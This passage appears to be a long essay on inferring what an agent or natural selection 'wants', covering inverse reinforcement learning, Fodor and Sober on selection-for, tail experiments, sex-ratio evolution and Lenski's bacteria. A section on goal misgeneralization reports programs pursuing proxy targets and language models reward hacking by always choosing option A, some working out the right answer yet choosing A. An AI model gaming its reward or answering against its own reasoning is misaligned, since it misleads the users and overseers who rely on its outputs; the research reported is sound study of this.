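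If Alice were a computer program, reading it might show whether she wants to win. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain have no names. Their example gives Veedrac's reply some support, but an observer would first have to work out what those parts represent.

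### What several environments reveal

Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Researchers in this field usually assume they know how the agent turns its preferences into actions, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann do not make. Under this assumption, observing the agent in different environments can reveal a great deal.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why behaviour may not identify a reward function. The first, which Amin and Singh call *representational*, is that some differences between reward functions never affect behaviour. An agent behaves the same if someone doubles all its rewards or adds 5 to each. And an agent that values everything equally might do anything, so no experiment can rule out that an agent is indifferent. The second, which they call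 *experimental*, is that other differences do affect behaviour, but not in the environment where the observer looked. Experiments in other environments can solve this problem.

Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square called x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, but less than x, and pass through y only when this doesn't make the journey longer. Moving the walls can reveal which is true. In one new maze, the agent chooses y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If it stays there, and each step of delay makes a reward worth 10% less, then y must be worth at least $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

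Amin and Singh also prove how much an experimenter could learn with complete control over the environment. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and eliminates half the candidates in each round until only the best state remains. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way, then offers each remaining state as an alternative to a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. If a dog were indifferent between a carrot and a gamble with a 40% chance of its favourite food and a 60% chance of its least favourite, the carrot would score 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving the range of possible scores seven times locates a score to within 1%.

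This procedure recovers everything about the reward except its zero and unit, but only because it assumes that the agent chooses optimally. An agent that always chose the worst option could complete the same experiments, and the resulting scale would reverse its preferences. Varying the environment therefore solves Amin and Singh's experimental problem but not the one that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which Amin and Singh wrote with Nan Jiang, also uses several tasks to identify the reward, aiming to predict what the agent would want in new ones.

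Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. They worked out exactly which reward functions fit such an agent's behaviour in a single environment. For any numbers $v(s)$ that an observer cares to assign to the states, there is one reward function that fits:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

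Here $f(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is how often the agent takes that action in that state. $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later, and $\lambda$ measures how random its choices are. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but the behaviour supplies only 30 independent facts, so 10 numbers remain free.

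The freedom arises because an action can be attractive in itself or because of where it leads. A dog may go into the kitchen because it likes the kitchen or because the kitchen leads to the garden. If its owner locks the garden door and the dog stops going into the kitchen, it was probably going there to reach the garden. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to identify the rewards, up to a constant added to all of them, as long as the environments differ in the right ways. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in measuring the behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards.

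Unlike Amin and Singh, Cao and colleagues also recover the scale of the rewards, because an agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more reward by it. For this they need to know $\lambda$ already, since doubling both $\lambda$ and all the rewards would leave the agent's behavior unchanged in every environment. A careless agent with strong preferences is therefore indistinguishable from a careful one with weak preferences, even without supposing that any agent always fails.

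*Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a more general form of the problem has the same difficulty in identifying rewards.

Cao and colleagues point out that if an agent can never reach a state, its behaviour provides no information about the rewards there, however long an observer watches. While the bone stays on the high shelf, an observer can't learn from the agent's behaviour how much the agent wants it.

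### Missing traits

When a population lacks a trait, natural selection may have disfavoured it, or the trait may never have arisen. A record of which variants increased can't distinguish these explanations. If a variant never existed, the record is compatible with any fitness it might have had, just as an agent's behaviour is compatible with any reward in a state it can't reach.

Introducing the trait is the equivalent of putting the bone on the floor. Suppose an experimenter adds carriers to a large population until they make up 1% of it. If they average 3% more offspring than the others, as in the earlier example, their share will rise to about 16% in 100 generations. If they average 3% fewer, it will fall to about 0.05%. The result applies only to the test environment, so a trait that does badly now might have spread in the past.

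Waiting for the trait to arise naturally is less informative. Even a new mutation with a 3% advantage disappears about 94% of the time, so a single disappearance is almost no evidence that selection disfavours it. If the same mutation arose 50 times and disappeared every time, the evidence would be much better, because a mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 5% chance of being lost all 50 times.

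In principle, someone could apply Armstrong and Mindermann's reversal to natural selection and say that it prefers the least successful replicators but always fails to produce them. This is less of a problem than it is with people. A smoker may sincerely want to stop, but there is no reason to think that natural selection has any wish apart from the changes it brings about. Biologists also know how natural selection works, so they don't have to infer the mechanism from the results.

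For natural selection, though, preference and ability are less separate than they are for the dog. The height of the shelf does not depend on the dog's taste in food. Selection might well favour a human retina that faced the other way, but it also prevents that design from evolving by removing the half-turned stages. To test whether selection would favour the reversed retina, an experimenter would have to introduce it complete, since introducing an intermediate stage would only show that selection removes that stage.

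## Which of several coinciding outcomes is the target

A frog that lives on flies spends its days snapping at small dark moving things, and almost all of those in its pond are flies. If the two always occur together, the frog hits both targets equally often, and a list of its catches can't show whether it is after flies or anything small, dark and moving.

An observer could dangle a small dark pellet in front of a frog to learn what makes it snap. It is harder to say what natural selection favoured in the frog's ancestors, which did well by catching flies and caught them by snapping at small dark moving things. The blog post *Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini on natural selection* (Evolving Thoughts, 2010) uses the frog to summarize an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. On this summary, nobody can say whether the frog is adapted to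 catch flies or small dark moving things, so nobody can say that selection acts on particular traits, and the theory of natural selection is false. The blogger, who had not read their book, thought the argument childish if that was all there was to it. The full argument is better, and it matters because anyone who attributes a preference to natural selection has to say what the preference is for.

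### Selection of and selection for

Most replies to Fodor rely on a distinction that the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober introduced in 1984 and restated in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008). There is selection *of* a trait if individuals with the trait are fitter on average than individuals without it. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

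Sober illustrates this with a child's toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010). It is a closed container divided by several disks, whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. It holds large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. If someone gathers all the balls at the top and shakes the toy, only the green balls reach the bottom. There is selection of small balls and of green balls, since they are the same balls. But there is selection only for being small, because a ball's width determines whether it fits through a hole and its colour makes no difference.

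Hearts are a biological example. They pump blood and make a thumping noise, so if animals with hearts replace animals without them, both traits spread. The pumping keeps the animals alive, and the noise spreads only because it comes with the pumping.

Genes that sit close together on a chromosome can spread together. Suppose a beneficial allele always has the same neutral allele beside it, and the neutral allele occurs nowhere else. As long as nothing separates them, the neutral allele will spread just as fast, which biologists call *genetic hitchhiking*. The frequencies of the two alleles stay identical, so we can't tell from them which allele is beneficial.

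Fodor's favourite example was a breeding experiment with silver foxes, which he described in the London Review of Books in October 2007. Over forty years and some thirty generations, the experimenters bred foxes for tameness. The tame foxes also tended to have floppy ears, short curly tails and patches of white fur. Nobody was breeding for curly tails, which came with tameness, and Fodor thought that they did nothing for the foxes' fitness.

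### Fodor's argument

Fodor accepted that there is a fact about what the fox breeders were selecting for, because breeders have minds and we can ask them. He denied that there could be such a fact about natural selection. He and Piattelli-Palmarini, both atheists who accepted that living things share common ancestors, developed the argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober sets out their argument roughly as follows, for two traits T and T* that exactly the same organisms have.

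1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true. For example, if the traits had come apart, T would have spread and T* would not.
2. Such claims can be true only if natural selection is a mind that chooses between traits, or if there are laws about which traits are selected for.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no laws about which traits are selected for.
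5. So there is never selection for T but not for T*.

Under Premise 1, "selected for" adds to "selected" a claim about what would have happened under different conditions, called a *counterfactual*. If pumping mattered and thumping didn't, silent hearts that pumped equally well would have spread just as well.

Premise 2 rests on the thought that a population's actual history contains no silent hearts, so something else has to settle what would have happened if there had been some. If there is a designer, the designer's intentions settle it. Fodor's example was St Mark's in Venice, where arches hold up a dome and have roughly triangular spaces between them, which he called spandrels. The arches and the spaces always occur together, but the architect wanted arches to support the dome, and the spaces were a by-product. Fodor thought that without an architect, only a general law could settle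 what would have happened.

Premise 4 rests on how much a trait's value depends on circumstances. Being large helps some animals and harms others, so there is no law that large animals do better. Fodor compared selection to getting rich. People get rich through inheritance, hard work, robbery or luck, and these have so little in common that nobody should expect a general theory of getting rich.

If the argument is sound, biologists can't say whether selection favoured polar bears for being white or for matching their surroundings. They then couldn't attribute a preference to natural selection, because the preference would have no definite object.

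### The replies and Fodor's answer

Several philosophers and biologists replied in letters to the London Review of Books. Simon Blackburn pointed out that eyes help animals by making them sensitive to light, though the extra protein in eyes also makes the animals very slightly heavier. He suggested that if the weight had been the advantage, flatfish might as well have had eyes on their undersides.

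Tim Lewens noticed that Fodor had already used the distinction Fodor was rejecting, between traits that selection favours and traits that merely come with them. Fodor had said that curly tails merely come with tameness because they don't improve fitness, and fitness requires no mind. Lewens suggested dyeing polar bears green to test which of their traits selection favoured. If they survived and bred as well as before, this would be evidence that selection favoured warm fur and that whiteness only came with it.

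Jerry Coyne and Philip Kitcher imagined that all the paler bears happened to have been born on a Thursday. Nobody would conclude that selection favoured being born on Thursdays, because the day of birth did not help the bears catch seals.

Daniel Dennett argued in his letter that a by-product must be a by-product of something, so spandrels depend on arches that serve a purpose. He also thought the foxes fitted easily into standard theory, as a reminder that selection on one trait can bring others with it.

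Sober argued that "selection for" is simply a causal notion, and that Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept such notions elsewhere. The two agree that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find out which one caused it by drinking each without the other. Biologists can test traits the same way. If two genes always occur together in the wild, a biologist can disable one, then the other, then both in the laboratory, and compare how well the animals survive and breed.

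Fodor replied in the London Review of Books that his critics had explained how people could find out which trait mattered, which wasn't his question. People can dye a bear or disable a gene because they have minds, he argued, but natural selection does neither. It responds only to the bears that exist, and whatever happens to the white ones also happens to the ones that match the snow. "Selection doesn't focus: it just happens," he wrote. In a later letter he agreed that an experiment could separate whiteness from camouflage, but objected that the theory of natural selection doesn't.

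### Where the argument fails

The toy is a counterexample to premise 2. It has no mind, and explaining it doesn't require a law about toys. A small red ball would fall through because of the size of the holes, which are an actual part of the toy. Nothing in the toy has to represent imaginary red balls for this to be true.

Fodor came close to granting this. In *Against Darwinism*, an article that Sober quotes, he wrote that the structure of the mechanism makes such counterfactuals true in the toy. Mechanisms are therefore a third possibility besides minds and laws. A polar bear's surroundings also include mechanisms, such as the eyes of seals and the way light reflects off snow, that could determine what would happen to a green bear.

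*What Darwin Got Wrong* objected to the toy example, arguing that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user. A cook sifting flour wants the small particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the large ones. Sober agreed that the user decides which end of the toy counts as success, but pointed out that the toy sorts by size either way. Natural selection doesn't need a user to decide what counts as success, because success is survival and reproduction.

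Premise 4 is also doubtful. Sober's counterexample is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of the sex ratio, which applies to populations that mate at random and in which sons and daughters take the same resources to raise. Suppose there are 60 males and 40 females, and together they have 120 young. Every youngster has one father and one mother, so males average 2 young each and females average 3. Parents who produce daughters will therefore tend to have more grandchildren, so selection favors producing daughters. This holds for any species that meets the conditions.

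Fisher's result follows mathematically from its assumptions, so some philosophers wouldn't call it a law. Sober answers that the argument needs only something that makes the counterfactuals true. If a mathematical model counts as a law, premise 4 is false; if it doesn't, premise 2 is false, because the model makes the counterfactuals true without being a law.

The toy seems to me the more damaging of the two examples, because a model like Fisher's exists for only some traits. There is probably no comparable general result about white fur, but whiteness could have helped a particular population of bears without one.

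Fodor may have wanted a weaker conclusion all along. Leiter Reports' *Fodor v. Sober on Natural Selection and Laws on Bloggingheads TV* (2010) describes a debate in which the key claim turned out to be that the distinction is real but the theory can't state any laws about it. Sober partly agrees, since there isn't much to say about what all cases of selection have in common. But the weaker claim doesn't prevent an observer from identifying what selection favours in a particular population.

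Fodor was right that a history of which organisms survived doesn't by itself distinguish between coinciding traits. His point is strongest as a claim about how people know things, although he insisted that he wasn't discussing that. To tell whether hearts were selected for pumping blood or for making a thumping sound, an observer has to separate the two traits, or know enough about how they work to predict what would happen if someone did.

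### Cutting and gluing tails

Fodor gave the example of a peahen that has met only big tails that were also colourful. He argued that selection can't distinguish her encounters with big tails from her encounters with colourful ones. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson published an experiment on a similar problem in the long-tailed widowbird of Kenya. The male's tail grows to about half a metre. Males with long tails might also be older or healthier, so if they attracted more mates, the tail wouldn't necessarily be the reason.

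Andersson caught males that already held territories. He cut some of their tails down to about 14 centimetres and glued the pieces onto other males' tails, lengthening them by about 25 centimetres. He left a third group alone. In a fourth group, he cut the tails and glued them back at almost their original length, in case the cutting or gluing itself had an effect. Because Andersson chose which males had long tails, tail length no longer correlated with age or health. Afterwards, the males with lengthened tails had more new nests in their territories, on average, than the other males.

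This is good evidence that long tails helped males attract mates at the time. It is weaker evidence about the past, when females may have had other preferences. A complete measure of fitness would also have to include how long the males lived. Lengthening a tail also increases its area, so females might have been responding to area rather than length.

### What remains indeterminate

Separating traits can rule out a by-product, but it won't always leave a single target. As Lewens pointed out in the London Review of Books, a polar bear dyed green is no longer white and no longer matches the snow. If it does worse, selection could favour both being white and matching the snow. Lewens didn't find this troubling, because bears match the snow by being white.

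An experimenter could separate whiteness from camouflage by changing the background. Blackburn cited ptarmigan and mountain hares, which change colour with the seasons, as evidence that camouflage helps generally and whiteness helps only where it provides camouflage. Whiteness still matters for polar bears, though. Coyne and Kitcher described a causal chain in which a change in DNA alters proteins in the hair follicles, the fur becomes paler, the bear is better hidden from seals, and it gets more food and has more young. Every link contributes, unlike a coincidence such as being born on a Thursday, and they saw no need to decide which link selection was "for".

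The frog's two targets are also steps in one causal chain. Its ancestors snapped at small dark moving things, which were usually flies, and the flies fed them. Suppose a plant begins to drop small dark seeds into the pond, and frogs can't digest them. If the frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, it will snap at drifting seeds. If selection favours frogs that get food, and some frogs inherit an ability to tell seeds from flies, those frogs will tend to leave more offspring. Both predictions could be correct, because one is about the frog and the other is about the population.

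Some philosophers need a single answer because they hold that what an animal's mental state represents depends on what evolution selected it for. According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011), indeterminacy is a major objection to such theories. Their defenders usually reply with Sober's distinction, which separates causes from by-products, and a well-known paper by Goode and Griffiths attacked that reply. The distinction seems unsuited to this problem, because flies and small dark moving things are both part of the causal explanation. Someone who only wants to predict what will happen can use whichever description answers their question.

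### The moved coin

Computer programs that learn from rewards provide a clear test, because an experimenter can make two outcomes coincide throughout training and then separate them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a program to play a video game called CoinRun (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end.

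When the researchers put the coin in random places, the program generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. It still avoided obstacles competently, so its ability had carried over to the new levels. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a program stays capable in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

A program that ignores coins will still bump into many of them, so getting coins doesn't by itself show that a program is seeking them. In a later paper on the game, *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline program. The trained program may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

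"The end of the level" was itself several coinciding outcomes, since the program might have been heading for the wall there or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the program could pass through. It went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the experiment as an example, but says that the program went to the coin's original location, which fits the wall test less well than "moving right" does.

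Another part of the program, which estimated how much reward to expect, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The program's estimates and its movements therefore pointed to different targets. Neither target was the coin, even though touching the coin caused the reward. A process can select for one outcome and produce something that pursues another, as may have happened with the frog.

A few training cases that separate the coinciding outcomes can make a large difference. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In another version, from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin appeared anywhere in the last fifth of each level during training, and the program learned to get coins anywhere.

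More recent tests suggest that the proportion needed varies with the task. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, the mouse pursued the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of mazes. In a second task, the cheese was usually on a dish, and separating the two in 1% of mazes was enough. The researchers also tried methods that keep returning to mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible result. Those mazes often separate the two targets, and in the corner task the methods succeeded when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of the original mazes.

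It is hard to predict which of two coinciding features a program will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, so colour counted for more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually counted for more in their mazes. They had each program choose between the objects in 276 pairs, and used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the program would choose more often. The programs had fairly consistent preference orderings, even over objects that training had given them no reason to rank.

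Language models can make the same kind of mistake. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics questions whose correct answer was always option A, then shuffled the options. Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got only 31% of the questions right, compared with 82% without the biased training. Some larger models still chose the correct answer wherever it was. Others worked out the right number but chose A anyway.

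## Whether natural selection returns to the same outcomes

To test whether natural selection returns to the same outcome, an experimenter can push a population away from the outcome that selection supposedly favours and watch whether it comes back. The experimenter can also start several populations in different states and see whether they end up alike. The sex ratio is a good trait to begin with because theory predicts a specific number, so an observer can't choose the target after seeing the result.

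### Fisher's argument

Fisher's model of the sex ratio, which Sober used against Fodor, explains why most species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so members of the rarer sex have more offspring on average, and parents who tend to produce that sex have more grandchildren. If the tendency is heritable, the alleles behind it spread and the rarer sex becomes more common. The advantage shrinks as the numbers even out, and reverses if that sex comes to outnumber the other.

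Suppose that a proportion $m$ of the population is male and that all parents have equally many young. If a proportion $x$ of a parent's young are sons, the parent's expected number of grandchildren is proportional to

$$G(x) = \frac{x}{m} + \frac{1-x}{1-m}$$

In a population that is 16% male, a parent with equal numbers of sons and daughters has 86% more grandchildren than a parent whose children are 16% male. If the population is 49% male, the advantage over a parent whose children match that ratio is only 0.04%. Selection is therefore strong when the population is very skewed but almost disappears as the sex ratio approaches balance.

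At exactly 50%, $G(x)$ is the same for every $x$, so a parent with only sons does as well as any other. The target is the sex ratio of the population, not of each family. As Voordouw explains in *Sex Ratio Theory in a Splash Pool* (2005), half the parents could have only sons and the other half only daughters.

Darwin came close to this argument in 1871. He saw that parents who produced fewer of the more common sex would have fewer "superfluous" offspring. But Seger and Stubblefield, in *Models of sex ratio evolution*, point out that he didn't compare the average success of males and females, or measure parents' success by their number of grandchildren. Darwin removed the argument from the second edition of *The Descent of Man* and wrote that it was safer to leave the problem for the future.

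Strictly speaking, Fisher's prediction is that selection equalizes the total resources parents put into sons and daughters, rather than the number of each. If a daughter takes twice as much food to raise as a son, the population should settle at two sons for every daughter. Each daughter then has twice as many young as each son, on average, but also takes twice as much food to raise. When sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, equal investment produces equal numbers, so we can't tell from a balanced population which of the two selection favours.

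Deaths after the parents have finished caring for their young don't change the sex ratio that selection favors. If half the sons die at that stage, the survivors have twice as many young each, so the average son, counting those that died, still gives his parents as many grandchildren as before.

### Pushing the sex ratio away from balance

The balanced sex ratio found in many species is weaker evidence for Fisher's argument than it seems. In species like ours, about half of a male's sperm carry an X chromosome and half carry a Y, which produces roughly equal numbers of sons and daughters whether or not selection currently favours a balanced ratio. Voordouw reports a consensus that such species don't support any adaptive theory of the sex ratio. They also usually lack heritable variation in the sex ratio, without which a population pushed off balance could not evolve back.

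David Conover and David Van Voorhees avoided this problem by using the Atlantic silverside, a small fish whose sex depends on both its genes and the temperature at which it develops. They kept five populations at constant temperatures for five to six years (*Evolution of a Balanced Sex Ratio by Frequency-Dependent Selection in a Fish*, 1990). The temperatures heavily skewed the sex ratio at first, but the rarer sex became more common in later generations until the two were balanced. This took between one and eight generations, according to a later review of these experiments in Tai's *The extraordinary sex ratios in the splash pool copepod Tigriopus californicus* (2014).

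The researchers kept the fish at an abnormal temperature, and the populations reached balance with this disturbance still in place. This is better evidence of compensation than a return to balance after the disturbance had ended would be.

*An experimental demonstration of Fisher's principle* (Carvalho, Sampaio and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment on the fruit fly *Drosophila mediopunctata*. Some males carry an X chromosome that makes them father mostly daughters, and the researchers used it to create populations with only 16% males. After 49 generations the proportion had risen to 32%, because the populations had accumulated alleles on other chromosomes, and these alleles shifted reproduction towards males, the rarer sex. The researchers calculated that reaching 49% would take 330 generations, or 29 years.

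The flies moved in the predicted direction but covered slightly less than half the distance to balance. The remaining distance is a projection. The shortfall matters because this was the first experiment to meet all the assumptions of Fisher's model, such as random mating and inheritance of the relevant alleles from both parents. According to Tai, platyfish reached balance in only three generations, but one of their sex-determining chromosomes passes only through females, which breaks the inheritance assumption and speeds up the change. Hybrids of two other fruit fly species took 16 generations.

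Travis Tai's own experiment used lines of *Tigriopus californicus*, a tiny crustacean that lives in splash pools on the Pacific coast and has no sex chromosomes. Earlier selective breeding had produced some lines with too many females and others with too many males. Tai stopped the selective breeding and followed the lines for up to 17 generations. In some lines, Tai removed the parents each generation, and in others the parents stayed and could breed with later generations.

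| Origin and initial bias | Males at the start | Generations to near balance, parents removed | Generations to near balance, parents left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguilar Point, too few males | 18–22% | 5 | 13 |
| Aguilar Point, too many males | 76–77% | 40 | No return detected |
| San Diego, too few males | 12–17% | 49 | 108 |
| San Diego, too many males | 73–74% | 12 | 32 |

These figures come from curves that Tai fitted to the data, and "near balance" means 45% or 55% males. Any figure above 17 generations is an extrapolation. But seven of the eight combinations moved towards balance, the female-biased lines by gaining males and the male-biased lines by losing them. A general tendency for males to become more common could explain only the change in the female-biased lines.

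Tai also kept control lines that had never undergone selection for either sex. Those from Aguilar Point stayed near balance, but those from San Diego stayed mostly female and showed no clear trend. By Fisher's argument, the San Diego lines should have gained males. Temperature also affects sex in this species, so incubator conditions may have interfered. Even so, the controls are a reason not to treat the return to balance as certain.

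Silversides can also recover from a change in body size, but slowly. According to Science News Explores' *Bringing fish back up to size*, Conover found this after spending five years studying whether the fish would shrink if people kept catching the large ones, and another five studying whether they could grow back. An observer who watched for only a year or two after the fishing stopped might have concluded that the population had no tendency to recover.

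### When the predicted ratio changes

A good theory of a target should also predict when the target will change. Fisher assumed a large population that mates at random. In many parasitic wasps, though, the young mate near where they hatch, so brothers compete for the same females. W. D. Hamilton worked out the consequences in *Extraordinary Sex Ratios* (1967).

If a single mother lays all the eggs in one place, extra sons only take matings from their brothers. She has the most grandchildren if she produces just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters. If several mothers lay eggs there, a son can also take matings from another mother's sons, so sons become more valuable.

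Suppose $n$ mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in one place. One of them makes a proportion $x$ of her young male, and the others each make a proportion $r$ male. Her number of grandchildren is then proportional to

$$W = (1-x) + \frac{x}{x+(n-1)r}\,\big[(1-x)+(n-1)(1-r)\big]$$

The first term counts the young of her daughters. The second is her sons' share of all the matings in the group, multiplied by the number of females available. She can't do better by departing from the others' ratio when

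$$r = \frac{n-1}{2n}$$

This gives 25% sons for two mothers, 40% for five and 45% for ten, and the share approaches Fisher's 50% as the group grows. Wasps should have slightly fewer sons because their males develop from unfertilized eggs, which changes how closely a mother is related to her inbred daughters. For two mothers, the corrected figure is about 21%.

John Werren tested the idea in 1980 with *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp whose young grow inside the pupae of flies. A wasp laying alone produced mostly daughters. A second wasp laying on the same pupa produced a larger proportion of sons, especially when she laid few eggs compared with the first. Tai cites similar results in fig wasps, which produce a more equal sex ratio when more unrelated females lay in the same fig.

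These experiments test behaviour that selection has already produced, since each wasp adjusts her own brood within minutes or hours. To observe a population evolving towards a new ratio, Macke, Magalhães and colleagues (2011) kept spider mites under different mating conditions for many generations, in *Experimental Evolution of Reduced Sex Ratio Adjustment Under Local Mate Competition*. Where brothers competed most strongly for mates, the mites evolved to produce a larger proportion of daughters. Females in those populations also lost some of their ability to adjust the ratio, while those under weaker competition kept it.

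The target also depends on where in the genome the relevant alleles are. A male passes his X chromosome only to his daughters. An X chromosome that disables sperm carrying a Y can therefore spread even while it makes males scarce. *Drosophila mediopunctata* has such a chromosome, and so do some stalk-eyed flies.

*X chromosome drive is constrained by sexual selection and influences ornament evolution* reports an experiment on stalk-eyed flies kept under several mating arrangements. Where the flies mated in pairs, the driving X chromosome spread rapidly and the sex ratio became more skewed. Some of these lines would have died out if the researchers had not limited the skew in the breeding population. Where females mated with several males, the driving X fell to about the frequency found in wild populations.

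The paired flies did not return to equal numbers. Selection on alleles elsewhere in the genome usually favours balance, but selection on this X chromosome does not. A prediction of equal numbers therefore needs to state the conditions under which it holds.

### Twelve histories and one new sugar

Unlike the sex ratio, most traits have no clear numerical target. Biologists can test whether these traits evolve the same way each time by letting many populations adapt to the same environment and comparing the results.

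Richard Lenski began the best-known experiment of this kind in 1988, when he founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, his laboratory transfers 1% of each population to fresh medium containing the same small amount of glucose. It also freezes samples at intervals, so researchers can revive an ancestor years later and grow it in competition with its descendants.

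For *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution* (1995), Travisano, Mongold and colleagues took one bacterium from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations and used it to start three new populations. They then grew all 36 populations on maltose, a different sugar, for 1,000 generations.

This design separates the effects of adaptation, chance and history. A change in the average of all 36 populations is evidence of adaptation to maltose. Differences between the three populations that share a founder must be due to chance, because those populations started with the same genes and lived in the same conditions. Differences between populations with different founders, beyond what chance would produce, are due to history.

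The twelve founders differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, which wasn't available while they were evolving on glucose. After 1,000 generations, the populations had similar fitness regardless of their founders. Cell size, a trait only weakly connected with fitness, depended more on history and chance.

An observer could therefore have predicted how well a population would grow without knowing its history, but would have needed that history to predict its cell size. The experiment also offers a way to distinguish a target of selection from a trait that merely changes alongside it. Cell size had changed as the bacteria adapted to glucose, so someone who watched only one population might have thought that selection favoured the size it reached.

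Similar fitness is a broad target, though. The populations that grew worst on maltose had the most room to improve, so the gap was likely to narrow somewhat however each population adapted. They all ended up growing well, but that doesn't show whether they did so in the same way.

### The same gene, but rarely the same mutation

In *The Molecular Diversity of Adaptive Convergence* (2012), Tenaillon, Rodríguez-Verdugo and colleagues looked for the genetic changes behind repeated adaptation. They kept 115 populations of *E. coli* at 42.2°C, which is hot for the bacterium, for 2,000 generations. They then sequenced the genome of one bacterium from each population and found 1,331 mutations, an average of between 11 and 12 per genome.

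Few exact mutations appeared in more than one population, but many populations had mutations in the same genes, or in genes that work together. *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes. If mutations landed at random and all genes were the same size, two populations with 12 mutations each would share a mutated gene less than 4% of the time. The real populations shared mutated genes far more often.

The populations also tended to adapt in one of two ways. Some had mutations affecting RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, while others had mutations in rho, a protein that helps stop the copying. Mutations of one kind seem to have made the other kind less useful, so a population's early mutations influenced its later ones, even though both ways of adapting led to better growth in the heat.

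How repeatable evolution looks therefore depends on how precisely an observer describes the outcome. It is very safe to predict that each population will grow faster at 42.2°C. Predicting that it will have a mutation affecting RNA polymerase or rho is less safe but much more informative. A prediction of the exact DNA change would usually be wrong. Repeated hits on a narrower target are stronger evidence, but most of the exact mutations appeared in only one population.

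Similar traits have evolved repeatedly in wild animals. *Contingency and Determinism in Replicated Adaptive Radiations of Island Lizards* (Losos, Jackman and colleagues, 1998) examines the anole lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. Each island has short-legged anoles that live on twigs, long-legged ones that live near the ground, and other types suited to other parts of trees. The lizards' family tree indicates that these types evolved largely independently on each island, since twig anoles from two islands are usually not each other's closest relatives.

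The match isn't complete. Jamaica has no equivalent of the slender anoles that live in grass and bushes elsewhere, and some islands have forms with no counterpart on the others. The researchers could see these mismatches because they compared the anoles of all four islands. A collection of striking resemblances from across the animal kingdom would leave out the lineages that faced similar conditions and evolved something else.

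Threespine sticklebacks have repeatedly lost most of their bony armour after moving from the sea into lakes and streams. In *Widespread Parallel Evolution in Sticklebacks by Repeated Fixation of Ectodysplasin Alleles* (2005), Colosimo, Hosemann and colleagues traced this mostly to one old version of a single gene. This allele is present at low frequency in the sea, so fish that colonized fresh water often brought it with them. The trait, the gene and even the allele repeat, but the lakes are less independent than they look because the change did not require a new mutation in each one.

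### The population that learned to eat citrate

The best-known outcome of Lenski's experiment happened only once. The medium contains a large amount of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use it and became several times denser. The other eleven still lacked this ability tens of thousands of generations later.

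One success in twelve could mean that the necessary mutation is very rare. If so, it should have been as likely at the start of the experiment as later on. The population could also have first acquired some other mutation that made citrate use more likely to evolve. In that case, the outcome depended on the population's history, which biologists call *historical contingency*.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested the two explanations in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*. They revived frozen bacteria from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. Citrate use reappeared several times, but only among descendants of bacteria from generation 20,000 or later. They also found no citrate-using mutants among trillions of cells of the original ancestor. The results favour the explanation that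 at least one earlier mutation had made citrate use easier to evolve.

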